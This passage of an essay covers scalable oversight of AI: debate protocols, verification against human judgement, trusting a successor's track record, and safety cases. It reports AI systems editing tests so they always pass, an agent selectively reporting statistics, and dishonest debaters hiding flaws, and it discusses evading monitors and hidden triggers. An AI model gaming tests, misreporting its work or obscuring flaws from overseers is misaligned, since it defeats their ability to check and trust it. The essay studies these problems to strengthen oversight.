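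This works if the critic can find the flaw. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020, a dishonest debater supports a wrong answer to an easy question with several claims, one of which must be false, but neither side can tell which. Suppose a number x is the product of two enormous primes. The dishonest debater says that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows the critic that x is not prime, so one of these claims must be false, but finding it would require factoring x, which nobody knows how to do quickly. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose unplanned in experiments.

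The claim "x is prime" can be refuted by a finite counterexample, namely a factor of x. But the overseer has no practical way to find such a factor, just as it has no practical way to find the coding assistant's secret trigger, and a second AI system can't help if the search is too hard for both of them.

A protocol from 2024 avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version in which one side reports its calculation bit by bit and a cross-examiner can stop it at any point. The verifier then checks only the disputed step. If the cross-examiner never objects, the first side wins, even if its calculation contains a mistake. Writing out everything also gives up the main attraction of debate, that the two sides can go straight to the point that matters.

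### The protocols of 2025 and 2026

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead let the critic be unsure. One debater, Alice, divides the question into subclaims, and the other, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, Bob gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. Alice can't do better than pick one at random, and Bob's estimate for it will probably be off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice's rewards are proportional to Bob's errors, so she gains little by hiding the flaw. An honest Alice can still win, because human judgement decides the last round and the rewards grow each round.

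Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. His winning strategy also depends on Alice's, and it works only on average over many questions. The original main theorem was wrong because it defined one condition incorrectly. Three of the authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper dates from July 2026.

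That condition is *stability*, which requires that small errors in the subclaims not change the conclusion much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) bases a simpler protocol on it. Alice states which subclaims are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim to debate further.

Suppose Alice argues that most of the 99 published papers on a question support some method, and says that 66 of them do. If most papers do not support it, at most 49 do, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't know which, but if he checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false report. If she had claimed a bare majority of 50, a single false report could have decided the outcome, and Bob's chance of finding it would have been only one in 50. The protocol lets him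 reject the second argument as too sensitive.

A single debate with five such rounds has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim. Running about 3,100 debates raises the chance to 95 per cent, whereas checking the full argument would involve 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, subclaims. Being honest on every question is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that can consult only the judge's opinions can do fundamentally better on these problems.

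The stability condition makes refutable claims hard to defend in debate. The obvious way for Alice to defend "no run ever sends the file out" is to divide the runs into groups and argue that every group is clean. One bad group would overturn the conclusion, so her argument is too sensitive to meet the condition, and she would lose even if the claim were true. She would need a different argument, such as a formal proof. Debate therefore works best for conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, and worst for flat prohibitions, which are the claims that proofs and monitors handle best.

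Chen and colleagues reach a similar limit with only one AI system, which answers questions from a verifier. Their method works if the result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. If the result can tolerate errors in 1 per cent of them, the verifier has to consult people on the order of a hundred times, however many judgements the full calculation would need. They cite a proof that no such method can work for every calculation, because if each judgement matters, the verifier must check them all. Asking several people each question and taking the majority answer can make a result less sensitive to individual errors.

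There is still little evidence from real debates. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 as some evidence that debate helps limited language models judge the output of others more accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the work mainly used standard datasets with known answers. Researchers can measure accuracy on such datasets, but the results don't show how debate performs when the debaters have far more knowledge than anyone who could mark the result. A large training effort for mathematics in 2025 used a related method, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism.

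### Relying on a successor's record

When an expert has been right before, people often defer to them even without being able to follow their reasoning. A logical inductor provably does something similar. If an efficient program produces an endless list of provable sentences, the inductor learns to give each new one a probability close to 1 by the time it appears. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* illustrates this with the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who checked them slowly. After confirming enough of them, Hardy begins to believe new ones long before he could prove them.

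This trust depends on feedback. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor has no lasting bias on a series of questions if it learns the answer to each one before it has to answer the next. They can't guarantee this for every series where the answers come late. An overseer who defers to an AI researcher also depends on feedback. A record of correct proofs is a reason to expect the next proof to be correct, but it is much weaker evidence for a forecast that a training method will keep models honest for ten years, since nobody has yet seen how such forecasts turn out.

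This matters most for the plan to hand alignment research to AI systems. Li and colleagues say that a program can check numerical answers, formal proofs and code with automated tests. They contrast these outputs with an open-ended social science project carried out by an AI agent. The agent might calculate hundreds of statistics and report only the most surprising one. Each number would be right, but an expert reading the agent's paper might not notice the selective reporting.

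Much alignment research mixes claims that can be checked mechanically with claims that need judgement. If an AI researcher finds a prompt that makes a model reveal a password, anyone can try the prompt, but if it concludes that a model has no hidden goals, the overseer has to judge whether it looked in the right places. Chen and colleagues quote the alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute as saying that a result about interactive proofs matters for AI safety only if it still holds when the computation draws on a source nobody can look inside, such as human judgement. By that standard, methods that cover only the mechanical part of the work are not enough.

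Even the checkable part of a record can mislead. Li and colleagues note that AI systems in badly configured coding environments often edit the tests so that they always pass. They cite a 2025 study in which some systems that learned to cheat this way went on to behave dishonestly in non-coding tasks. A high pass rate may therefore be a sign of bad character, in which case an overseer who trusted the system with research because of its coding record would make things worse.

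### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lets an overseer combine refutable claims with claims that need judgement. Suppose a company wants a successor to do alignment research on its internal servers for six months. The safety case might contain the following parts.

| Claim | Main support | What could show that it is false |
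|---|---|---|
| Every outgoing request passes through the gate. | a proof and a monitor | one request that bypasses the gate |
| The successor sabotages fewer than one experiment in a thousand. | 3,000 experiments that people checked and found clean | several sabotaged experiments, though only as strong statistical evidence |
| The company has listed every way the successor could cause serious harm. | expert judgement | a harm that nobody listed, perhaps too late |
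| The successor's research advice is sound. | debate and its record on questions with known answers | no single agreed test |

If the company accepted only refutable claims, it would keep the first row and discard the rest, but then it could not justify using the successor for research at all. The safety case shows where it relies on weaker grounds. It also lets the company choose a suitable method for each claim, such as proof for the first and debate for the last.

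However, the argument is sensitive in Li and colleagues' sense, because one false claim is enough to defeat it. If the overseer is 95 per cent sure of each of the four claims, the chance that all four are true may be as low as 80 per cent. The company can make the argument more robust by using barriers that back each other up. If two barriers each have a 5 per cent chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail in only one case in 400. But if both depend on the same package registry, a single flaw there can defeat them together, and the chance that both fail can rise to one in 20.
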